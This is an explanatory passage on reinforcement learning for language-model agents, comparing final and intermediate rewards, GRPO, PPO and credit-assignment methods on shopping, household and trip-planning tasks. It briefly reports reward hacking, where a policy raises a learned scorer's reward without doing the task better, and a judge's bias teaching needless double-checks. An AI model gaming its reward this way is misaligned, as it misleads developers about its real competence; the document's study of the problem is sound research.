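# Balancing intermediate and final rewards when training language-model agents on long tasks

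## Long tasks, rewards and the policy update

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a program or a second model scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) traces three phases in its use on large language models: training on human preferences from 2022, training on mathematics and code with checkable answers from 2023, and training agents from 2024. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many actions, such as web searches or computer commands, and reads each result before choosing the next action.

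An agent can receive a final reward, or outcome reward, once at the end of a task, based on whether it completed the task. It can also receive intermediate rewards for apparent progress along the way, which papers also call process, step-level or turn-level rewards. The final reward is more trustworthy, but an agent that seldom finishes its task will seldom earn it. Intermediate rewards arrive often but can teach the agent the wrong behavior, because an action that looks like progress may not help complete the task. A developer who uses both must decide how large each reward is, how much weight to give the intermediate one, and how far a single update may change the model.

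### A shopping task in twenty turns

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. An agent searches, opens product pages, picks options and then buys something. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars.

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A turn is one action by the agent (its reasoning and the query or click that follows) plus the shop's response. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at the task. The table shows an invented rollout for the sneaker task, with an invented intermediate reward of 0.2 for each of three signs of progress. WebShop itself gives a reward only at the purchase.

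| Turns | What the agent does | Intermediate reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Searches for black-and-blue sneakers, opens one, finds no mention of rain in the description, goes back | 0 | |
| 6–11 | Searches for waterproof shoes, opens a boot on the second page, finds that it has a hard sole, goes back | 0 | |
| 12 | Searches for waterproof sneakers with cushioned soles; a fitting shoe is among the results | 0.2 | |
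| 13 | Opens the fitting shoe | 0.2 | |
| 14–15 | Reads the description and returns to the product page | 0 | |
| 16 | Selects black and blue | 0.2 | |
| 17–19 | Selects a size, checks the overview, returns | 0 | |
| 20 | Buys | | 1 |

Turns 1 to 11 receive no reward of their own under either scheme, though some may have helped. The hard-soled boot, for example, may have led to the better query at turn 12.

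Two other test environments are common in this research. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) puts an agent in a text simulation of a house, where it does chores such as heating a potato and leaving it on the countertop. *TravelPlanner* (2024) has an agent plan a trip, including transport, meals, sights and lodging. The plan must satisfy the traveller's stated demands and eight kinds of common-sense rule.

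### Two meanings of "dense"

Papers describe rewards as dense or sparse, but "dense" has two meanings. It can mean that rewards arrive at many turns, like the three rewards of 0.2 in the table. It can also mean a final reward with partial credit, which carries more information than pass or fail but still comes only once. Zhang, for instance, uses the word for the single score a reward model gives a whole chatbot response.

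WebShop's own reward gives partial credit. The sneaker instruction has four requirements: waterproofing, a soft sole, the colour and the price. An agent that buys a waterproof black-and-blue sneaker for 80 dollars, but with a hard sole, meets three of the four and earns 0.75. Yao and colleagues also multiply the reward by a factor for product type, so an item of the wrong type scores low even if its attributes match. They count the task as a success only when the reward is exactly 1. Their best agent in 2022 averaged 62.4 points out of 100 but fully succeeded on only 28.7% of instructions.

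The other two environments have the same pair of measures. An ALFWorld agent that puts a cold potato on the countertop has met one of three goal conditions, so it gets a third of the credit but does not count as successful. TravelPlanner has a "micro" pass rate, the share of individual constraints met, and a "macro" pass rate, the share of plans that meet all of them. For a single plan that meets seven of the eight common-sense constraints, the micro rate is 0.875 and the macro rate is 0.

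A graded final reward distinguishes a nearly right purchase from a hopeless one, so it can be used to rank rollouts. It cannot rank the turns within a rollout, because all the turns that led to the hard-soled sneaker share the same 0.75. Rewards given at individual turns can rank them. It is safer to use "intermediate rewards" only for rewards given at individual turns, and "graded final reward" for a single reward at the end that allows partial credit.

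### Return, baseline and advantage

The return of a rollout is the sum of all its rewards. The return-to-go at turn $k$ is the sum from that turn onwards:

$$R_k = r_k + \gamma\, r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-k} r_T$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$, $T$ is the last turn, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a final reward of 1 at turn 20 adds 0.38 to the return at turn 1. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of long agent tasks, sets $\gamma$ to 1. With all earlier rewards at zero, the return then equals the final reward.

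In the sneaker rollout, with $\gamma = 1$ and only the final reward, the return-to-go is 1 at every turn, so the dead-end search at turn 1 gets the same value as the good search at turn 12. Adding the intermediate rewards gives 1.6 at each turn up to the twelfth, 1.4 at turn 13, 1.2 at turns 14 to 16 and 1.0 after that. These values are still a poor guide to which actions were good. The dead-end search at turn 1 has a higher return-to-go than the click on the right shoe at turn 13, only because more of the rollout lies ahead of it.

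The return-to-go still has to be compared with what the agent could have expected anyway, which is called the baseline. The advantage is the return-to-go minus the baseline. If rollouts that reach the situation before turn 13 collect 0.9 from there on average, then opening the fitting shoe has an estimated advantage of 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. The advantage is positive if things went better than usual after the action and negative if they went worse. Any single estimate is noisy because it also reflects luck later in the rollout, so training relies on averaging over many rollouts.

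### The policy gradient

Training should raise the policy's expected return, which is the average return over all possible rollouts, weighted by their probabilities. A small change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ changes those probabilities. The slope of a probability with respect to $\theta$ equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, and sampling from the policy already weights rollouts by their probabilities. To estimate how the expected return changes with $\theta$, it is therefore enough to run the policy, multiply each rollout's return by the slope of its log-probability, and average the results.

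Three simplifications follow. The log-probability of a rollout is a sum over the agent's actions and the environment's responses, and the responses do not depend on $\theta$ once the actions are fixed, so they drop out. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the return-to-go can replace the full return. And subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 and their slopes therefore sum to 0. The result is the policy gradient, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give as an average over single steps and which for whole rollouts reads:

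$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T} A_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\right]$$

$J$ is the expected return, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over rollouts, $s_k$ the situation at turn $k$, $a_k$ the action taken, $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ the probability the policy gave that action, and $A_k$ the advantage. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. The update moves them in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction moves them further.

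The baseline considerably affects the noise in the update without changing its average. Suppose two sneaker rollouts earn rewards of 0.75 and 1. Without a baseline, the update makes the actions in both more likely. Subtracting their mean, 0.875, as the baseline changes the weights to −0.125 and +0.125, so the update makes the actions in the better purchase more likely and those in the worse one less likely.

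### GRPO and PPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, gets its baseline by running the same task several times. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, where the subscript now counts rollouts, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Every token (word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in rollout $i$ gets this same advantage.

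Suppose four attempts at the sneaker task earn graded rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.177, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the same attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. The policy update now discourages the two nearly right purchases as strongly as the worst one, whereas with graded rewards it neither encouraged nor discouraged them. When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

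*DeepSeekMath* also describes an early method for using intermediate rewards. A process reward model, which is trained to score single steps of reasoning, scores each step of each answer. The algorithm normalises these scores with the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group. It then gives each token an advantage equal to the return-to-go, which is the sum of the normalised scores from the token's own step to the end. Three steps with normalised scores of +1, −0.5 and +0.5 get advantages of 1, 0 and 0.5. The second step scored below average but is not penalised, because the third step's score offsets its own.

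The advantage still has to become an update. Rollouts are costly, so developers often make several updates from one batch, and after the first of these the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the 2017 method of Schulman and colleagues, tracks the difference with the importance ratio, the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO then limits how much the update can gain by moving that ratio. GRPO takes over this clipped objective, here in per-token form:

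$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{i}\ \operatorname{mean}_{t}\ C_\varepsilon(\rho_{i,t}, A_i)\Big]$$

$$C_\varepsilon(\rho, A) = \min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over tasks $q$ and the groups sampled for them, the outer mean over the $G$ rollouts of a group, and the inner mean over the tokens of rollout $i$. $o_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of rollout $i$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the one that produced the rollouts. $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio, $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping range, and clip replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer of those two limits.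 In agent training, only the tokens that the model wrote should count, because it doesn't choose the shop's replies. The original formula also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Several later works leave this penalty out, including *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a mathematics agent that uses tools.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the objective for a token with advantage +1 rises with the ratio up to 1.2 and is flat beyond it, so making the token still more likely brings no further gain. For a token with advantage −1, the objective is flat once the ratio falls below 0.8. But if that token has become more likely, with a ratio of 1.5, the minimum of −1.5 and −1.2 is the unclipped value, −1.5, so the gradient still acts at full strength to make the token less likely. The clip removes only the incentive to go further in a direction that already looks like an improvement.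 On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

Unlike GRPO, PPO computes the advantage using a second network, the value function $V(s)$, which it trains to estimate the future reward from each situation. The simplest advantage is the reward at the turn plus the change in the estimate, $r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$. If the estimate is 0.3 before turn 13 and 0.7 once the fitting shoe is open, that turn's advantage is +0.4 (with $\gamma = 1$) even though it receives no reward. A good value function can therefore give different turns different advantages even when the only reward is the final one, which plain GRPO cannot do.

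Good value functions are hard to train, though. The network is usually about as large as the policy, and it has to predict the outcome from a half-finished attempt. DeepSeek-AI (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that this is especially hard in long reasoning, where the model may later revise or contradict what it first wrote. In their comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when the parameter controlling how PPO blends estimates over later steps was at a common default, and came close to GRPO once they tuned it. Wang and colleagues also omit the value function, citing the computation it requires and its unreliability on long tasks. Much of the interest in intermediate rewards arises because they can restore the differences in credit between turns that GRPO lost by dropping the value function.

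### Scale, weight and step size

With both kinds of reward in play, one update of the policy takes roughly this form:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \operatorname{mean}_{i,t}\; C_\varepsilon\!\left(\rho_{i,t},\ \frac{F_i - \bar F}{\sigma_F} + \lambda\, \frac{P_{i,k} - \bar P}{\sigma_P}\right)$$

$F_i$ is the final reward of rollout $i$, and $P_{i,k}$ is the intermediate reward, or its return-to-go, at the turn $k$ that contains token $t$. $\bar F$ and $\bar P$ are the averages of the two. A developer has three things to set:

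- the scale of each reward, through the divisors $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_P$, which are standard deviations under separate normalisation and 1 if the rewards go in raw;
- the intermediate-reward weight $\lambda$;
- the size of the step, through the learning rate $\eta$ and the clipping range $\varepsilon$.

A published value of $\lambda$ means little without the scale of the rewards it multiplies. For example, if one rollout in a group of four succeeds, the final reward of each failed rollout is 0.25 below the group mean, or −0.58 after division by the standard deviation. Suppose that in one of the failed rollouts the agent opened the right shoe at turn 13 and received an intermediate reward 0.1 above average. If the standard deviation of the intermediate rewards is also 0.1, the normalised value is +1. With $\lambda = 1$, the normalised sum is +0.42, so the update makes the click on the shoe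 more likely despite the failure. With the same $\lambda$ and raw rewards, the sum is −0.15, so the update makes the click less likely. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.3 makes the normalised sum negative too, at −0.28.

The learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the whole gradient, so under plain gradient ascent, doubling both reward terms has the same effect as doubling $\eta$. Common optimisers such as Adam weaken this link because they rescale each parameter's gradient by its recent size. *DeepSeekMath* used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and DeepSeek-R1 used $3 \times 10^{-6}$. The clipping range, set by $\varepsilon$, affects only tokens whose probability has already changed. Published values of $\varepsilon$ differ widely. It was 0.2 in the best robot runs of 2017 and 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1.

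### The DeepSeek-R1 precedent

For a while, intermediate rewards seemed unnecessary. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training on mathematics, code and logic used only rule-based rewards at the end of each response. Its precursor, R1-Zero, was scored equally on whether its answer was correct, judged against a known solution or by running test cases, and whether its reasoning was inside the required tags. Reinforcement learning, with no prior training on worked examples, raised R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek kept learned reward models for general requests, where no rule can check the answer.

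The team had also tried a process reward model and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step is correct. They also wrote that a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task any better, and that retraining the scorer to keep up takes extra computation. The same model was still good at picking the best of several finished answers, and they cautioned that their failures did not show that the approach cannot work.

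DeepSeek-R1 was trained mostly on single long responses, without feedback from an environment, and the team reported that slow evaluation had limited its use of reinforcement learning on software engineering. Agent tasks are longer and divided into more turns. Zhang puts them at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering set-up with an average of about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, the final reward penalises the dozens of sound actions after it just as much. Of the 56 credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey, which runs to July 2026, 31 deal wholly or partly with agents and 21 with reasoning alone. In *The Horizon Gap*, which covers 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also find that a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers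 respond by constructing signals for individual steps.

One of DeepSeek's objections is weaker for agents, since each turn, with its action and response, already provides a distinct step. The other two also apply to agents. Wang and colleagues consider it even harder to define a correct step in an interactive task, where correctness depends on context, and a learned scorer of turns is as vulnerable to reward hacking as a learned scorer of reasoning.

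## Why the final reward teaches little when success is rare

Small risks of error compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes 60 turns and each turn independently goes right with probability 0.9. The whole rollout succeeds with probability $0.9^{60}$, or about 0.2%, which is one attempt in 556. At 0.95 per turn the success rate is 4.6%, and at 0.99 it is 55%. Real agents do somewhat better because they can undo some mistakes, as the shopping agent did when it backed out of the page for the hard-soled boot, but an agent that is fairly competent at every turn can still fail almost every long task. In this example, the average failed rollout contains 54 good turns out of 60 and receives a final reward of 0.

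### Dead groups

A group is dead when all its rollouts earn the same final reward, so that GRPO learns nothing from it. If each of $G$ rollouts succeeds independently with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail reward leaves the group dead with probability

$$P_{\text{dead}} = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that all the rollouts succeed and the second the chance that all of them fail.

| Success probability | Dead groups, 8 rollouts each | Dead groups, 32 rollouts each |
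|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (the 60-turn example) | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 99% | 92% | 72% |

With a success probability of 1% and groups of eight, the agent has to finish about 13 groups, or 104 long rollouts, for each group it can learn from. The last row shows that the same thing happens once the policy has mastered a task.

A larger group is more likely to include a success, but the size needed grows quickly as success becomes rarer. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to choose the group size. To see at least one success with probability $\tau$, a group needs about $\ln(1-\tau)/\ln(1-p)$ rollouts. For $\tau$ = 80%, that is 32 rollouts at a success probability of 5%, about 160 at 1%, and about 895 in the 60-turn example. Another common remedy is to discard dead groups, which keeps them from diluting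 the batch but doesn't recover the compute used to generate them.

### One success in eight

The groups that survive have a different problem. If $m$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed, the mean reward is $m/G$ and the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(G-m)}/G$. Dividing by it gives these advantages:

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-m}{m}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{m}{G-m}}$$

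Suppose each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's population standard deviation. With four successes in eight, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. With one success in eight, the success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so the success pushes the policy seven times as hard as any single failure. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) divides by the sample standard deviation instead, which gives +2.47 and −0.35. Without any division, the values would be +0.875 and −0.125.

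GRPO gives that large push to every turn of the lucky rollout, including dead-end searches. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to GRPO on agent tasks, arguing that it cannot distinguish a pivotal action from a redundant one.

Such errors tend to cancel over many successes. A useless search appears in failed rollouts about as often as in successful ones, so the updates that make it more likely are offset by those that make it less likely. With a single success, the update reinforces whatever habits the lucky rollout happened to contain, and the next few groups for the same task will probably contain no successes and so correct nothing. Pu and colleagues suspect that this pattern of mostly no signal and then a spike is why some earlier researchers found their hardest tasks harmful and dropped them from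 training.

### Hard tasks and small models in TravelPlanner

Two experiments on the trip-planning benchmark fit this explanation, though neither separates it from other explanations. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with a 3-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked examples and solved 12.2% of the test tasks. They trained copies of it on 1,000 tasks of differing difficulty. Easy tasks typically set only a budget, while hard ones add requirements for transport, meals and lodging.

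Training on hard tasks alone brought the success rate to 25.9%. The rate was 45.3% with easy tasks alone, 41.1% with medium tasks alone, and 49.9% with a mixture of the three. Wu and colleagues conclude that success on the hard tasks was too rare for the model to learn even basic common sense. The detailed scores partly support this. After hard-only training, 48.4% of plans met every common-sense rule, compared with 83.0% after mixed training. But the plans met all the traveller's own demands almost as often (47.2% against 51.0%), so the model did learn much of what it could from the hard tasks. The reward also gave partial credit early in training and became pass-or-fail only later, so rare success cannot have left the model without a useful reward throughout.

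The other experiment compared GRPO with two methods designed to make better use of the rollouts. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal. ARPO branches off extra rollouts at points where the model becomes uncertain about its next token.

| Model size (parameters) | Success before reinforcement learning | GRPO | DAPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 30.1% | 36.9% | 37.5% |
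| 3 billion | 12.2% | 48.2% | 45.6% | 47.5% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.4% | 58.3% |

The starting success rates suggest why the smallest model benefited. With a pass-or-fail reward and the groups of eight that Wu and colleagues used, these rates would leave at least 56%, 35% and 17% of groups without a learning signal. The actual rewards gave some partial credit, so the real shares were probably lower, but their order should be the same. A model that already succeeds on a fifth of its attempts needs extra exploration less, and ARPO increased the compute for the 7-billion run by about half, from 368 to 547 GPU-hours.

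The models differed in reward as well as size, because the largest trained on a reward with more partial credit than the two smaller ones. But the two smaller models shared a reward, and GRPO was already slightly ahead at 3 billion parameters, so the extra partial credit cannot explain the whole reversal.

### Progressive Point Matching

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which an agent with only a final reward needs over 12 million samples to see a single success. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each turn right would succeed about as rarely on a task of about 155 turns.

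The method starts from one reference solution per task. A language model breaks the solution into "reasoning points", intermediate results such as a lemma or a subtotal, and works out which points depend on which. During training, a judge model reads the rollout up to the end of each segment and counts the points reached. The segment's reward is the increase in that count. If the policy has reached three points after the first segment and five after the second, the two segments receive rewards of 3 and 2.

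Simply rewarding each point reached could favour a rollout that collects many points but never finishes over one that reaches the answer by a shorter route. Fu and colleagues therefore count a point as reached once the policy has reached everything that depends on it. A policy that reaches the answer then gets credit for every point, whatever route it took. The segment rewards add up to the final count, and only a rollout that reaches the answer gets the maximum. So if some policy can reach the answer every time, the same policies are best under these rewards and under the final reward.

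Their theorem concerns the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate, meaning the size of its average divided by its standard deviation. Suppose a task has $n$ points, and the policy reaches each one with probability $c$ once its prerequisites are in place. As $n$ grows, the ratio changes as follows:

- With only a final reward, it shrinks in proportion to $c^{n/2}$.
- With the share of points reached, paid once at the end, it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, under some conditions on how the points depend on one another.
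- With a reward at each turn, it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ if the points are independent, and stays roughly constant if each depends on the one before.

With $c = 0.9$, increasing the number of points from 20 to 60 cuts $c^{n/2}$ from 0.35 to 0.04. The ratio improves only with the square root of the number of rollouts, so a final reward needs about 68 times as many rollouts for an equally clear gradient, while partial credit at the end needs three times as many. The turn-level result has exceptions. If most points depend on one that the policy seldom reaches, the ratio can fall as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The analysis is also simpler than GRPO in practice, because it subtracts no baseline and credits each turn only with its own point, ignoring later points that the turn made possible.

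The experiments match the theory fairly well. Fu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM-Infinite, a generator of arithmetic word problems of adjustable length, using the same number of tokens for each reward. The two right-hand columns show the runs that used both the point count and the final reward.

| Problem length (operations) | Before training | Final reward only | Points counted once, at the end | Points counted by segment |
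|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4% | 68.4% | 75.8% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 8.4% | 33.4% | 41.5% |
| 24 | 5.6% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 19.1% |

Segment rewards did not help on short problems, but on the longest problems only training with them made much progress. Training with a more conventional intermediate reward, in which a judge rated whether each segment was logically correct, reached just 8.0% on the longest problems. Progressive Point Matching scored 19.1%, but only 6.3% without the final reward and 7.1% with division by the standard deviation.

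Fu and colleagues then chose 382 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 16 attempts. Only about 0.2% of rollouts were usable for training with a final reward, compared with about 95% with the point count. GRPO left the success rate at its starting value of 0.4%. Progressive Point Matching raised it to 3.5%, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose from 2.3% to 14.8%. These runs had a limit of 4,096 tokens in training and 16,384 in testing. When the training limit was 8,192 tokens, the policy tended to guess an answer early and stop. In those runs, leaving out the rule about shortcuts made no clear difference (4.1% success without it and 3.9% with it), although the guarantee depends on that rule.

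On a more ordinary set of mathematics problems, where the untrained model already solved 41.6% of the held-out tasks, the method had only a small advantage over GRPO, solving 45.9% against 44.1%. On a 2025 competition set, GRPO did slightly better. The method therefore helps most when success is rare, which is consistent with the dead-group arithmetic. It needs a reference solution for every task and a judge that can recognise the solution's steps. Fu and colleagues tested it on puzzles and mathematics, and left long tool-using tasks such as software engineering to future work.

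### The case for the final reward alone

If the final check is sound, a policy that earns the final reward more often has become better at the task. Someone with a reliable final check might reasonably prefer to run more rollouts than to add a second reward that could be wrong.

A mathematical argument in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) also suggests that GRPO assigns credit more finely than it appears to when rollouts in the same group begin with identical text. Suppose four attempts at the sneaker task earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the success shares its opening search with one of the failures. Those two rollouts have advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, so the shared search receives an average push of +0.58. It would receive the same push if it had its own reward of 0.5, the average reward of the two rollouts. Sullivan and Koller prove that this equivalence holds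 for every shared opening if training makes one update per batch and weights all tokens equally. GRPO therefore contains an implicit process reward, which estimates how well rollouts turn out from a given point.

In their runs on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six answers had shared openings. The overlap grew during training as the policy's answers became more alike.

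This weakens the claim that GRPO treats all steps alike, but it helps less on long agent tasks because the shared text has to match token for token. Once the wording of a search differs between two rollouts, they share no later text, and every later turn gets its own rollout's final reward. If all rollouts in a group get the same final reward, all the averages are equal, so the implicit reward is also zero.

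Sullivan and Koller also found a fault in the implicit reward. If the best rollout in a group shares its opening with two poor ones, the update can make that opening less likely three times, once for each rollout. They showed this in a toy task with 16 paths. One path gave a reward of 1, the others with the same first step gave −1, and the rest gave 0.7. Over five runs, GRPO found the best path early in training but had stopped taking it entirely by the end. A version that counts each shared opening once took the best path about 75% of the time. So even a perfectly accurate final reward can steer training away from the best policy.

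Pu and colleagues argue that final rewards seem inadequate on long tasks mainly because researchers sample too few rollouts. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday apps and automatic tests check the result. They gave a reward of 1 if all tests passed and 0 otherwise, sampled 32 rollouts per task, and took several measures to keep the policy stable. Success on the standard test set rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. Groups in which every rollout failed disappeared within about ten updates, and the hardest tasks kept providing a signal long after the policy had mastered the easy ones. Removing those hardest tasks lowered the result to 73.5%. This is compatible with the TravelPlanner finding, because the trouble there came from training only on hard tasks.

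With groups of eight, the result was 63.1%, but that run also had only a quarter as many total rollouts, so the effect of group size can't be separated from the effect of more data. Pu and colleagues call separating the two the most important open check on their main claim. They also tried a "dense" reward for the share of tests passed, which is a graded final reward. It gave 77.7%, and they treat the small difference from 79.5% as no more than suggestive. They did not test rewards for single turns, and they trained each variant only once.

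The agent's initial success rate also matters. An agent that starts at 22.8% succeeds more than a hundred times as often as the one in the 60-turn example, so a group of 32 attempts will rarely all fail. The main run still took 259,200 rollouts and about 2,690 GPU-hours for 90 training tasks. Pu and colleagues repeated the approach on software repair, with a small penalty for attempts that produced nothing to test, and success rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. They limit their conclusion to tasks in which the agent runs code and a program can check the outcome.

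Film-trailer editing gave similar results for tasks of moderate length. Using only a graded final reward, Zhao and colleagues raised a model's score by at least 0.15 on each of three task types that took 30 to 40 turns, and by 0.05 on a fourth type that took more than 60. The comparison is rough because the types have different scoring rules.

At least one developer of large models also relies mainly on the final reward. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes agent training on coding, tool use and web search with rewards for the outcome of the whole rollout. For search, the main signal is whether the final answer is correct, but where possible the developers add light checks on intermediate search results to discourage aimless searches and unsupported answers. *Agent World Model* (2026), a research project that generates artificial environments for training agents, states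 that outcome rewards alone may be insufficient for tool use. But its intermediate signal is simple: a tool call in the wrong format ends the rollout at once, with a reward of −1.

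## Where intermediate rewards come from and how they err

Ideally, an intermediate reward would equal how much a turn changes the chance of final success, as measured by a perfect value function. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so every intermediate reward is either an estimate of the change or a proxy for it. Its errors consist of noise and bias.

Noise in intermediate rewards averages out over many rollouts, but bias does not. If an action leads to success 80% of the time, a single try gives an estimated success rate of either 0 or 1, with a standard error of 0.4. Sixteen tries reduce the standard error to 0.1. Smaller updates also reduce the effect of noise. A judge model that gives 0.1 too much for every needless double-check will still do so after a million rollouts, and the policy will learn to double-check needlessly. To correct this, a developer has to repair the reward or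 make sure that the final reward outweighs the bias.

### Credit from recurring states

One way to avoid a second goal is to compute the credit for each turn from the final rewards. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) do this with GiGPO in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. Several rollouts of one task often pass through the same web page or room, and a single rollout may return there several times. GiGPO relies on these recurring situations, which Feng and colleagues call anchor states.

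Once the rollouts have finished, the algorithm collects all the turns that start from one anchor state. It computes the discounted return from each of these turns onwards and subtracts their mean. In one version it also divides by their standard deviation. The result is a step-level advantage, which it adds to the usual advantage of the whole rollout:

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{rollout}} + \omega\, A_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$$

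Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1 and did not tune it.

Suppose two attempts at the sneaker task reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent opens the hard-soled boot, goes back, opens the fitting shoe and buys it three turns later. In the second, it clicks through to the next page and never finds a suitable shoe. With a final reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the returns are 0.77 for opening the boot, 0.86 for opening the shoe and 0 for the next page. Normalising these returns gives advantages of +0.60, +0.81 and −1.41. GRPO would have given both clicks in the successful attempt the same advantage. However, the two clicks get different advantages here only because of the discount, and with $\gamma = 1$ each would get +0.71.

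The policy can raise these step-level advantages only by succeeding more often or sooner, so the method adds no second goal. The method doesn't help when every rollout in a group fails, because all the returns are then zero, apart from any small penalties for invalid actions. When every rollout succeeds, the discount still favours quicker routes.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO without division by the standard deviation succeeded on 86.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 67.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter version, GiGPO reached 90.2% and 75.2%, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. All results are averages over three random seeds. Removing either the step-level or the rollout-level advantage made the results clearly worse. GiGPO needs no additional model or rollouts, and its extra arithmetic took 0.54 seconds in an iteration of about 363 seconds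 (0.15%).

GiGPO groups turns that start from exactly the same state, so in an environment where no state recurs, it becomes plain GRPO. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of states occurred only once. Early in training, more than a fifth of the groups held ten or more turns, because the agent kept returning to the same states. By iteration 140, most groups held six to eight turns, close to one for each of the eight rollouts.

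Agents can also see the same screen in different situations. Suppose the task is to put two potatoes on the countertop. Two agents at the fridge see the same screen, but one has already delivered a potato and is closer to success. If the agent that is further along also tends to choose a different action, that action gets credit for the earlier progress. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) raises this objection to grouping by repeated states. The error is a bias because more rollouts would not remove it. In most cases, though, the small number of turns in each comparison is a larger problem.

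### Rare lucky actions

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when GiGPO compares a common action with a rare one. In its example, eight rollouts reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. One takes action B and succeeds. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each success gets an advantage of +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Action A averages −0.05 per try and action B gets +0.38. The update therefore makes B more likely and A less likely, even though B was tried only once.

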